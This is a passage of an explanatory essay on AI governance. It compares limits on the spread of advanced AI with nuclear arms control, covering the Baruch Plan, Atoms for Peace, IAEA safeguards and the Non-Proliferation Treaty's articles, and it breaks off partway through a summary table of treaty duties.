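# Limiting the spread of advanced AI without permanent haves and have-nots: lessons from arms control

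## What non-proliferation means and why AI is compared with nuclear weapons

Non-proliferation is the effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more holders, whether or not its present holders give it up. Governments have pursued it for decades with nuclear weapons, through treaties, inspections and export limits. More recently, researchers and company heads have discussed whether similar measures could limit the spread of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Under any such policy, some states keep using the technology while others do without it. States have quarreled over the terms on which the others do without it for as long as nuclear non-proliferation has existed.

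The usual reference point is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and limit its military use. The agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), writers on international AI governance cite these safeguards more often than any other model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also held up the agency as a guide, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for a regulator on its scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, cites both positions and argues against them.

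### Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation

Writers do not use the terms "arms control", "disarmament" and "non-proliferation" consistently. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a United Nations lexicon, describes arms control as political or legal constraints on how states deploy their military means. A state under arms control may keep all its weapons, while disarmament removes some or all of them. The lexicon classes non-proliferation agreements and export controls as arms control, but *Theoretical foundations*, a chapter of an online course, treats non-proliferation as a separate undertaking and calls it "always asymmetric".

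Non-proliferation is worth separating from arms control because the states involved have less interest in common. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's classic 1961 definition, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), bases arms control on interests that potential enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the cost of competition, and containing the violence if war comes. Two rivals with large arsenals can both see the value of these aims. A possessor (a state that holds the technology when the rules are made) and a non-possessor share less, but they still share something, since a state that forgoes the bomb is safer if its neighbour forgoes it too.

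A treaty can forbid a technology to everyone, or it can let the states that already have it keep it and forbid everyone else to acquire it. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the first approach. It bans chemical weapons for all parties and requires any state with stocks to destroy them, so the same rule covers every party even if only a few have anything to destroy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 takes the second approach, allowing five states to keep nuclear weapons while the rest pledge to have none. Inspection also differs. Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that all parties to the chemical treaty face the same verification, while nuclear safeguards are compulsory for the non-nuclear states and voluntary for the five. An agreement that lets possessors keep a technology and bars others from acquiring it, usually in return for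 promises, is an exclusionary bargain.

### Why a state would accept an unequal rule

*Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Hurd, 1999) distinguishes three reasons a state may obey a rule: it fears punishment, it sees the rule as serving its own interest, or it regards the rule as legitimate, meaning that it believes it ought to obey. Legitimacy in this sense depends on the state's own belief, so an outsider may still think the rule unjust, and Hurd makes no claim about whether any particular rule deserves obedience. A regime that relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance and enforcement, and Hurd expects poor compliance whenever the enforcer is not watching.

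Hurd traces the belief to the content of the rule, the procedure that produced it and the body that issued it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested a longer list of sources on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read a short description of the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave ratings without reading a description. A statement about equal say in decisions raised confidence by 0.26 points, one about equal distribution of benefits by 0.38, and one about solving problems effectively by 0.37. The largest effect, 0.53, came from a statement about the organisation's effect on democracy at home, which has no obvious counterpart in arms control. The respondents were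 citizens answering an online survey, not governments weighing a treaty, so the exact sizes mean little here. But fair procedure, fair terms and good results each raised confidence, which is evidence against the idea that a regime only needs to produce good results.

Tannenwald argues that states can tolerate unequal rules as long as the inequality has a principled basis. In the nuclear case, that basis is an exchange in which most states renounce the weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states undertake to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. If the self-interest of the powerful replaces that exchange, Tannenwald expects the arrangement to lose its legitimacy.

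From this one can draw five questions to ask of any regime that restricts a technology:

1. Are the obligations the same for all?
2. Do the possessors' duties have dates, and does anyone check them?
3. What do non-possessors receive, and is it a right or a favour?
4. Who decides?
5. Can a state's status change?

A promise without dates and checks is hard to enforce. The IAEA monitors non-proliferation, but Tannenwald notes that no comparable institution monitors disarmament and that the nuclear powers have firmly rejected proposals to create one.

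Benefit sharing means giving non-possessors that accept the limits access to the peaceful uses of the technology. If that access is a right rather than a favour, it is supposed to continue even when the supplier's goodwill ends. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, analysed the long dispute over such help in a commentary for the Hiroshima Report (2013), which assesses how well states comply with their nuclear commitments. Governments disagree about how much help is due, how to weigh it against stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether need or the market should determine who gets it. Developing countries also object to being excluded from the "exporter clubs" that write the rules of trade. These clubs, also called supplier groups, are informal bodies of exporting states that agree which goods to withhold and from whom.

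Formal organisations give outsiders more of a voice, though not an equal one. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, reports that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the general conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. A newcomer can at least qualify for a seat based on technical capability by acquiring that capability, but it cannot join a closed list of nuclear possessors. Tannenwald sees the suspicion that the present division between states with and without nuclear weapons is permanent as the core of the nuclear regime's troubles.

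A regime can have good answers to these questions and still be ineffective. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the same things for every party, but it has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it.

### What there is to withhold in AI

Nuclear controls restrict access to plutonium and enriched uranium. A chain reaction needs one or the other, and few states can obtain either without help. Both are radioactive, which helps inspectors find them, and both come in finite quantities that can be tracked from one store to the next. Civilian demand is limited, with nuclear power supplying less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no single input like this. A government or company could withhold chips, model weights, access to a model running on its own machines,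 or knowledge. Of these, chips are the most like uranium and knowledge is the least.

Chips are the closest match to uranium. They supply the computing power for training and running frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Chips can't be copied digitally, and very few firms can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument of Sastry and colleagues that this concentration gives governments control over hardware that they lack over data and algorithms. The same work acknowledges that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Horowitz and Kahn add that smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China. A more awkward difference is the civilian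 value of chips. The same chip can serve a hospital, a bank or a weapons laboratory, so a state that is refused chips because of their military use also loses many civilian uses.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Once a developer has published them, nobody can recall them. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel to such a release and warn that it could undermine controls on hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists measures that might slow the spread: tighter security inside AI companies, regulations and international norms on releasing weights, and the companies' own policies. Still, the civilian case for release is strong, because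 anyone can download an open model and adapt it to local needs.

A company can also keep the weights and sell access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet to a hosted model, and the company can refuse or cut off any customer it can identify. Detection then depends on the supplier's own records. Customers can save the answers but never hold the model, and they get much of its civilian value for as long as the supplier permits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the nuclear bargain as a similar form of conditional access, in which states receive peaceful technology if they submit to safeguards. Fuel banks are an even closer parallel. They are shared stocks of reactor fuel for states that agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Tannenwald writes that many non-nuclear states saw this as the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them".

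Knowledge is the hardest to contain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, as a model for restricting research ideas. But Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Toby Ord concludes from this, in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. An inspector also has little hope of detecting an idea in someone's head. And while a bomb design has hardly any civilian use, a better training method improves harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

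AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, whereas governments built and guarded the weapons. McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the US government has less control over these companies. A government that promised other states it would limit AI would first have to restrict its own companies.

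### Does the comparison help?

Despite the many differences between AI and nuclear weapons, researchers draw on nuclear history in several ways. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that deal mainly with AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, and reviewed 43 of them. Some examine whether secrecy worked in the 1940s. Others adapt Cold War strategy, including a proposal that rival powers leave their AI infrastructure open to attack to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead. A third group looks for international institutions to imitate, and a newer group borrows from the domestic regulation of reactors and from nuclear liability law.

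Hatz's central finding is that much of this use of the analogy does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely similar. Concepts such as deterrence and stability help writers say precisely how the two technologies differ. Writers also draw lessons from failures. Many of the studies examine the IAEA and advise against copying it, because software is intangible and changes fast, and because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. The nuclear record also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

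The review describes how writers use the comparison but does not test whether their lessons are right. Its sample also leans towards people who find the comparison worthwhile, because Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory. Still, it seems correct that one can learn from a regime's mistakes without supposing that AI is like uranium, and the mistakes may be the most useful part for relations between states. Several of the proposals rely on a club of technologically advanced countries, and Hatz records the criticism that such clubs risk creating or deepening global stratification. Critics say the same of the nuclear regime.

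Others think the comparison does harm. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks. Horowitz and Kahn make the most direct case against a non-proliferation framework. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is a weapon. They also argue that AI has no input that outsiders cannot get. Chips come closest, but smuggling, Chinese competition and more efficient algorithms all weaken control over them. Finally, they see AI's strategic value as increasing gradually, so that an old model is just less useful than a new one, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position.

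Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can obtain elsewhere. On this view, export controls delay the spread of AI, and governments have to decide how to use that time. Horowitz and Kahn would use it to work on standards bodies like those that already coordinate civil aviation and telecommunications.

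Smuggling shows that controls can be evaded, but it doesn't settle whether they can work, because a temporary lead may last long enough to be useful. Baker, in a study covered by Hatz's review, argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. Time may be the tighter constraint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

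Other parts of the objection also concern fairness between states, although Horowitz and Kahn do not develop them that way. If AI is useful almost everywhere, a state that accepts limits on it gives up more than a state that renounces the bomb and keeps its reactors, so it has to receive more in return. The word "cartel" raises the question of who decides, since the sellers in a cartel set the terms. And because the value of AI comes in degrees, it is hard to say which states count as possessors. A nuclear test shows that a state has the bomb, but for AI someone has to choose a threshold, in chips or in capability, and keep moving it as models improve. A state could therefore become a non-possessor just because its AI had not improved. It would still have models just below the threshold, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its non-possessors no nuclear weapons.

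## Two American offers: the Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would hand its atomic industry to an international body and eventually give up its bombs. The plan failed within months. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, and the United States made a more modest offer, Atoms for Peace, to help with the peaceful uses of atomic energy. That offer led to the IAEA and to a large trade in civilian reactors. In both cases the United States had to decide what it would give, and whether to give it before or after other countries accepted controls.

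### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and led intellectually by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over all dangerous atomic energy activities. Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

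The consultants did not believe inspection alone could work. A state that ran its own uranium plants for peaceful reasons could turn them to making bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, an inspector who found one in national hands would know at once that it was illegal. So the Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and production plants, and do the research on explosives. Countries could still operate power stations and laboratories under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, points out that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible, although people at the time believed it was.

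The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and every government seized the plants on its soil, no single country would get them all. Once the plan was fully in force, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, the material for them or the plants that made it. The rule would then be the same for everyone, as it later was for chemical weapons. The hard part was the transition, because the United States started with all the bombs.

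### Who goes first

The consultants saw this difficulty and separated the steps that had to come in a fixed order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come first, since everything else the Authority did would depend on it. The United States could hand over its plants, bombs and laboratories early or late without affecting whether the system worked. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that the timing "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the controls, and the consultants left it for diplomats to negotiate.

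The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that Americans should give up their atomic monopoly because it would fade within five to twenty years whatever the country did. It also reassured them that the plants and stockpiles would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department sold the report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet officials could read that passage too.

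President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded that no veto protect a state that broke its promise not to build bombs, and much of the later argument was about this demand.

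The Soviet Union relied on the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Yet the demand to remove it had little practical value, as Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, pointed out. If a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Council. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had stressed the demand so heavily to the American public that he could no longer compromise on it.

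The order of steps had more practical consequences. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full know-how once an adequate control system was working and penalties were in place. The survey of uranium and thorium would come near the beginning. If both governments had signed, foreign experts would have travelled through the Soviet Union to map its ore. By the end of the survey, the United States would have learned much of what it wanted to know while keeping its bombs, its factories and the right to go on producing. If it then judged the controls inadequate, it could have left having given up almost nothing.

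Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace had seen the same problem in 1946, arguing that the Soviet Union held only "two cards", its secrecy about its research and about its ore, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the plan let the Americans keep making bombs through most of the transition. Baruch's changes strengthened this complaint, but it also applied to the consultants' version, which left the handover of bombs to the end and gave no date for stopping production.

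Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put the steps in nearly the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and states that had them would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement. Each state would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed before anyone had a tested way of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

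Each government wanted the other to be the first to take a step that was hard to reverse. A state cannot take back a map of its mines once it has shared it, and a state that has destroyed its bombs is exposed until it can build more. Both sides accepted the idea of stages, since the UN resolution that created the commission called for them, but nobody found a sequence in which both were safe at every stage.

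### Did the order of steps sink the plan?

On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote effectively ended its chances, although token debate continued into 1948. OSTI's *international control*, part of an official US history, records that the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

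In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that a rival will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

The Soviet complaint about the order of steps described the plan fairly accurately. The American drafters had themselves written that the United States would stay ahead if the transition failed. But the complaint explains less well why the plan failed, because there is little sign that a better order would have changed Stalin's answer. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

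His cables from the last months of 1946 support this reading. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay by the historian David Holloway, follows the messages between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In a speech on 29 October Molotov attacked the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Nine days later he warned Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for leaving out international control, and he proposed adding permanent inspection bodies to it. Stalin agreed within two days. Holloway thinks the two men wanted a coherent public alternative and may not have considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either.

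American support was also weak. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The army was shrinking, and officials were relying on the bomb to hold off a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many also expected the American monopoly to last for years, which gave them little reason to trade it away. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. In 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test, a US intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

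Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The hardest cause to remove seems to have been the problem of inspection, since any access thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have shown it where to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because American generals including Curtis LeMay favoured a preventive attack while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. Better drafting would not have solved this problem. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different conditions, such as rough equality of military power between the two states.

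Their account depends mostly on American records, because historians have done less work on the Soviet side, and it concerns a single case. Still, the order of steps seems to have given the Soviet government a respectable reason for a refusal it would probably have made anyway. The other members were also less offended than the complaint suggests, since ten of them voted for the plan, though several were American allies. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and were asking other countries to go without it.

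### Atoms for Peace and the agency it produced

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that the nuclear regime grew out of the instruments states were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. Atoms for Peace is a good example. President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 that the leading nuclear governments should each contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it and allot it to medicine, farming and electricity. No state had to disarm or open its territory first, and Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that work could begin before the world agreed on a general inspection system.

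The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. Suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States used civilian nuclear exports to win influence, as Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk (2023). This trade helped countries move towards enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes can yield fuel for a bomb. The agency kept two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear technology and administering safeguards.

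Safeguards work like an audit. A state keeps records of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the state's records, while seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The aim is to detect missing material before the state can turn it into a weapon. The agency uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might require, of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. It checks material that could quickly be used in a weapon more often than material that would need long processing.

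At first these safeguards covered only particular items, such as a reactor whose supplier had insisted on inspection, so a state could run an uninspected plant next door. Comprehensive safeguards, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its non-nuclear members, cover all the nuclear material in a state. But inspectors still worked mainly from what the state declared, so they could miss a great deal. In the early 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

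The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on far more of its nuclear industry, including mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors had mostly confirmed that declared material was where it should be, but now they could also look for undeclared material. Acceptance is voluntary, and Robichaud puts the number of states with a protocol in force at 140. Even the stricter rules leave enrichment and reprocessing legal, so a patient government can come close to building a bomb without breaking them.

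### Seats on the Board and money for assistance

The agency's founders settled the veto question that had occupied Baruch by allowing vetoes over heavier penalties but not over findings of violations. Under the agency's Statute, its governing body, the Board of Governors, takes most decisions by simple majority, so no single state can block a finding that another has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board can then cut off assistance and report the case to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose heavier penalties, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

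Under the Statute, the outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats by designation. It designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production, and then the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover. Each region also has a quota of the elected seats. The Board has used political discretion in deciding which members are "most advanced". In 1977 it gave the seat for Africa to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the larger nuclear industry and an apartheid government. So the other governors can push a state out of the privileged group for reasons unrelated to technology.

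The benefits are less secure than the inspections. Through its technical cooperation programme, the agency trains staff and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding, pest control and, in some countries, nuclear power. Safeguards draw on the regular budget, to which every member must pay an assessed share. Technical cooperation relies mainly on a separate fund, for which the agency sets a yearly target and suggests how much each member should give, but members may give less. Developing countries have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". A non-possessor under comprehensive safeguards is legally required to admit inspectors, but the help it receives depends on what other governments choose to pay that year.

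### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Atoms for Peace rested on the hope that states would use nuclear technology peacefully and not build weapons. But research reactors produce plutonium, and engineers who learn to handle nuclear fuel acquire some of the skills a weapons programme needs. India's 1974 test, for instance, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A single case cannot show whether such help made weapons more likely in general, so political scientists have studied the question statistically.

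Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article in *International Security*, "Spreading Temptation", examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. The link was strongest for states that also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear help lowers the cost of a bomb and gives leaders confidence that they could build one, and that a later security crisis makes them want to. He extended the argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

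In "Talking Peace, Making Weapons" (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested the IAEA's own programme in a similar way. They separated assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes from uranium ore to spent fuel, from other aid. States that received fuel-cycle assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so the agency's assistance may encourage what its inspectors are supposed to prevent.

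A government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the same pattern could appear in all such studies even if the help changed nothing. Counting agreements also gives a contract for medical isotopes much the same weight as a contract for a reactor, and some agreements lead to few deliveries. Matthew Kroenig, who debated Fuhrmann's findings in *International Security* in 2010, places the danger in a narrower group of transfers that he calls sensitive assistance: weapons designs, bomb-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing.

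Nicholas Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017) raises a different objection. Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such a programme adds technical capacity, but argues that it also draws the attention of inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and that a state that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

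The two sides measure different things, since a state can sign many agreements without ever running a power reactor. They may both be partly right, because help makes a bomb easier to build, while continued dependence on the helper gives a state more to lose by trying. The balance would then depend on what the supplier delivers. A radiotherapy machine contributes almost nothing to a weapon, while an enrichment plant contributes a great deal and also frees its owner from buying enriched fuel abroad. Weapons programmes are also rare, so even a large relative increase in risk leaves most recipients without one. This is consistent with reactors having spread to dozens of countries while only nine states now have the bomb.

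The timing of Atoms for Peace probably mattered as much as its content. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to submit to controls first and wait for the American concessions. Eisenhower's programme reversed that order for the countries it served. It provided reactors and training from the 1950s, while comprehensive safeguards followed in the 1970s and the Additional Protocol in 1997. Governments could join without first trusting a promise, which helps explain why so many did. But once a supplier has delivered a reactor and trained its operators, it can withhold only fuel, parts and new projects, so tightening the rules each time meant persuading states that already had much of what they had wanted. A supplier has more leverage if it delivers in instalments, each tied to a working check, and supplies the equipment closest to weapons use last or not at all.

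## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: five states keep their weapons and the rest agree to have none

Atoms for Peace had not required the countries it supplied to give up nuclear weapons, and by 1963 American officials were worried about how far the weapons might spread. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might have them within ten years. His list, which Robichaud gives in Asterisk, included Sweden, India, Japan and Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They wrote its core provisions in private, and other governments then had less than ten months to change the rest.

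### A request for balance

By the autumn of 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed conflicting draft treaties. Eight non-aligned countries tried to reconcile the drafts with a resolution: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 19 November 1965 as resolution 2028. No country voted against it, though Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstained.

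The resolution set out five principles. The treaty should have no loopholes through which nuclear weapons could spread. It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should be a step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament. It should have workable provisions to make it effective, and it should leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

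The Assembly did not define "balance", and governments read it differently. The eight wanted tangible steps to stop the arms race and shrink existing stockpiles. India went further, arguing that the treaty had to end both the spread of weapons to new states and "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) recounts how the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who banned drinking though he was a drunkard himself. The Soviet Union later held that a treaty that only stopped the spread would benefit every country, nuclear or not.

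### Two governments write the draft

The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly and France boycotted. The main obstacle was West Germany's possible role in a joint nuclear force that the United States had been planning with its NATO allies. The Soviet Union would not accept any arrangement that might put Germans in command of nuclear weapons. A declassified history of the Johnson years by staff of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) dates the breakthrough to private talks that began in September 1966. The United States agreed to wording that ruled out the joint force without naming it. By December, William Foster, the agency's director, and Alexei Roshchin, his Soviet counterpart, had a tentative text of the treaty's first two articles.

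The United States had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, attacked Foster in public. To calm the allies, the United States answered their questions in writing. It told them that the treaty covered only bombs, warheads and other explosive devices, and did not restrict anything it did not expressly forbid. American weapons could therefore stay in West Germany under American control, NATO could go on planning for nuclear war, and a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. Foster presented these readings to the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, who replied only that they did not bind his government.

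Negotiating safeguards took another year. The European Community's atomic agency, Euratom, had its own inspectors, but the Soviet Union dismissed their work as allies inspecting one another. Euratom's five non-nuclear members feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that France, which would be exempt, would gain an advantage. Many other non-nuclear states thought it discriminatory to inspect only them, and Canada pressed this objection within NATO. The United States asked Britain to join it in voluntarily opening civilian plants to inspection. The Soviet Union refused to admit any inspectors, and the IAEA's historian concluded that the United States could do nothing more about the charge of discrimination if it wanted a treaty.

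On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the treaty, with the safeguards article left blank. They filled it in on 18 January 1968, having agreed that the IAEA would verify compliance but could use Euratom's records.

Meanwhile the other delegations had little to negotiate. At the end of the 1967 session the co-chairmen left the other countries' papers out of the committee's report, to prevent an early debate in the General Assembly. They also opposed a conference of non-nuclear states that Pakistan had proposed in 1966. When they could not stop it, they agreed to support it in return for a delay until August 1968, when the treaty was already open for signature.

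### What the articles require

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the treaty's eleven articles as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. They may keep their own weapons, improve them and build more. Under Article II, every other party agrees not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device. The broader phrase matters because engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil works, and such a device could also serve as a bomb.

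The treaty does not define "manufacture". Australian officials wanted to know how close to a weapon they could come, so that they would not fall behind if India or Japan joined and then left. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American officials told them that a party could enrich uranium and stockpile fissionable material under safeguards, and could study plutonium metal in the laboratory. They said that making initiators, the parts that start the chain reaction, would look suspicious, and that building a prototype bomb would clearly break the treaty.

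Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, although China had first tested a bomb only a little over two years before the cutoff. A state that builds a bomb later is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and any of the five would remain a nuclear-weapon state even if it destroyed all its warheads. Changing the definition would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board.

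The fixed date prevented other states from qualifying later by testing a bomb. Without it, the treaty would have rewarded what it was supposed to prevent. But the fact that five states had already tested does not explain why they deserved their status.

Article III commits the non-nuclear parties to comprehensive safeguards. It also bars every party, including the five, from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state except under safeguards. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" are to help others, with consideration for developing areas, but the article does not specify how much help any party must give.

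Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The duty is to negotiate, and it applies to all parties, including those without nuclear weapons.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to hand over weapons (I) | The five | From entry into force | No designated body |
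| Not to make or acquire weapons (II) | All other parties | From entry into force | IAEA, through safeguards |
| To accept safeguards (III) | All other parties | Talks within 180 days, agreement in force within 18 months of their start | IAEA |
| To share peaceful technology (IV) | All parties | None | No designated body |
| To negotiate on disarmament (VI) | All parties | "At an early date" for ending the arms race | No designated body |

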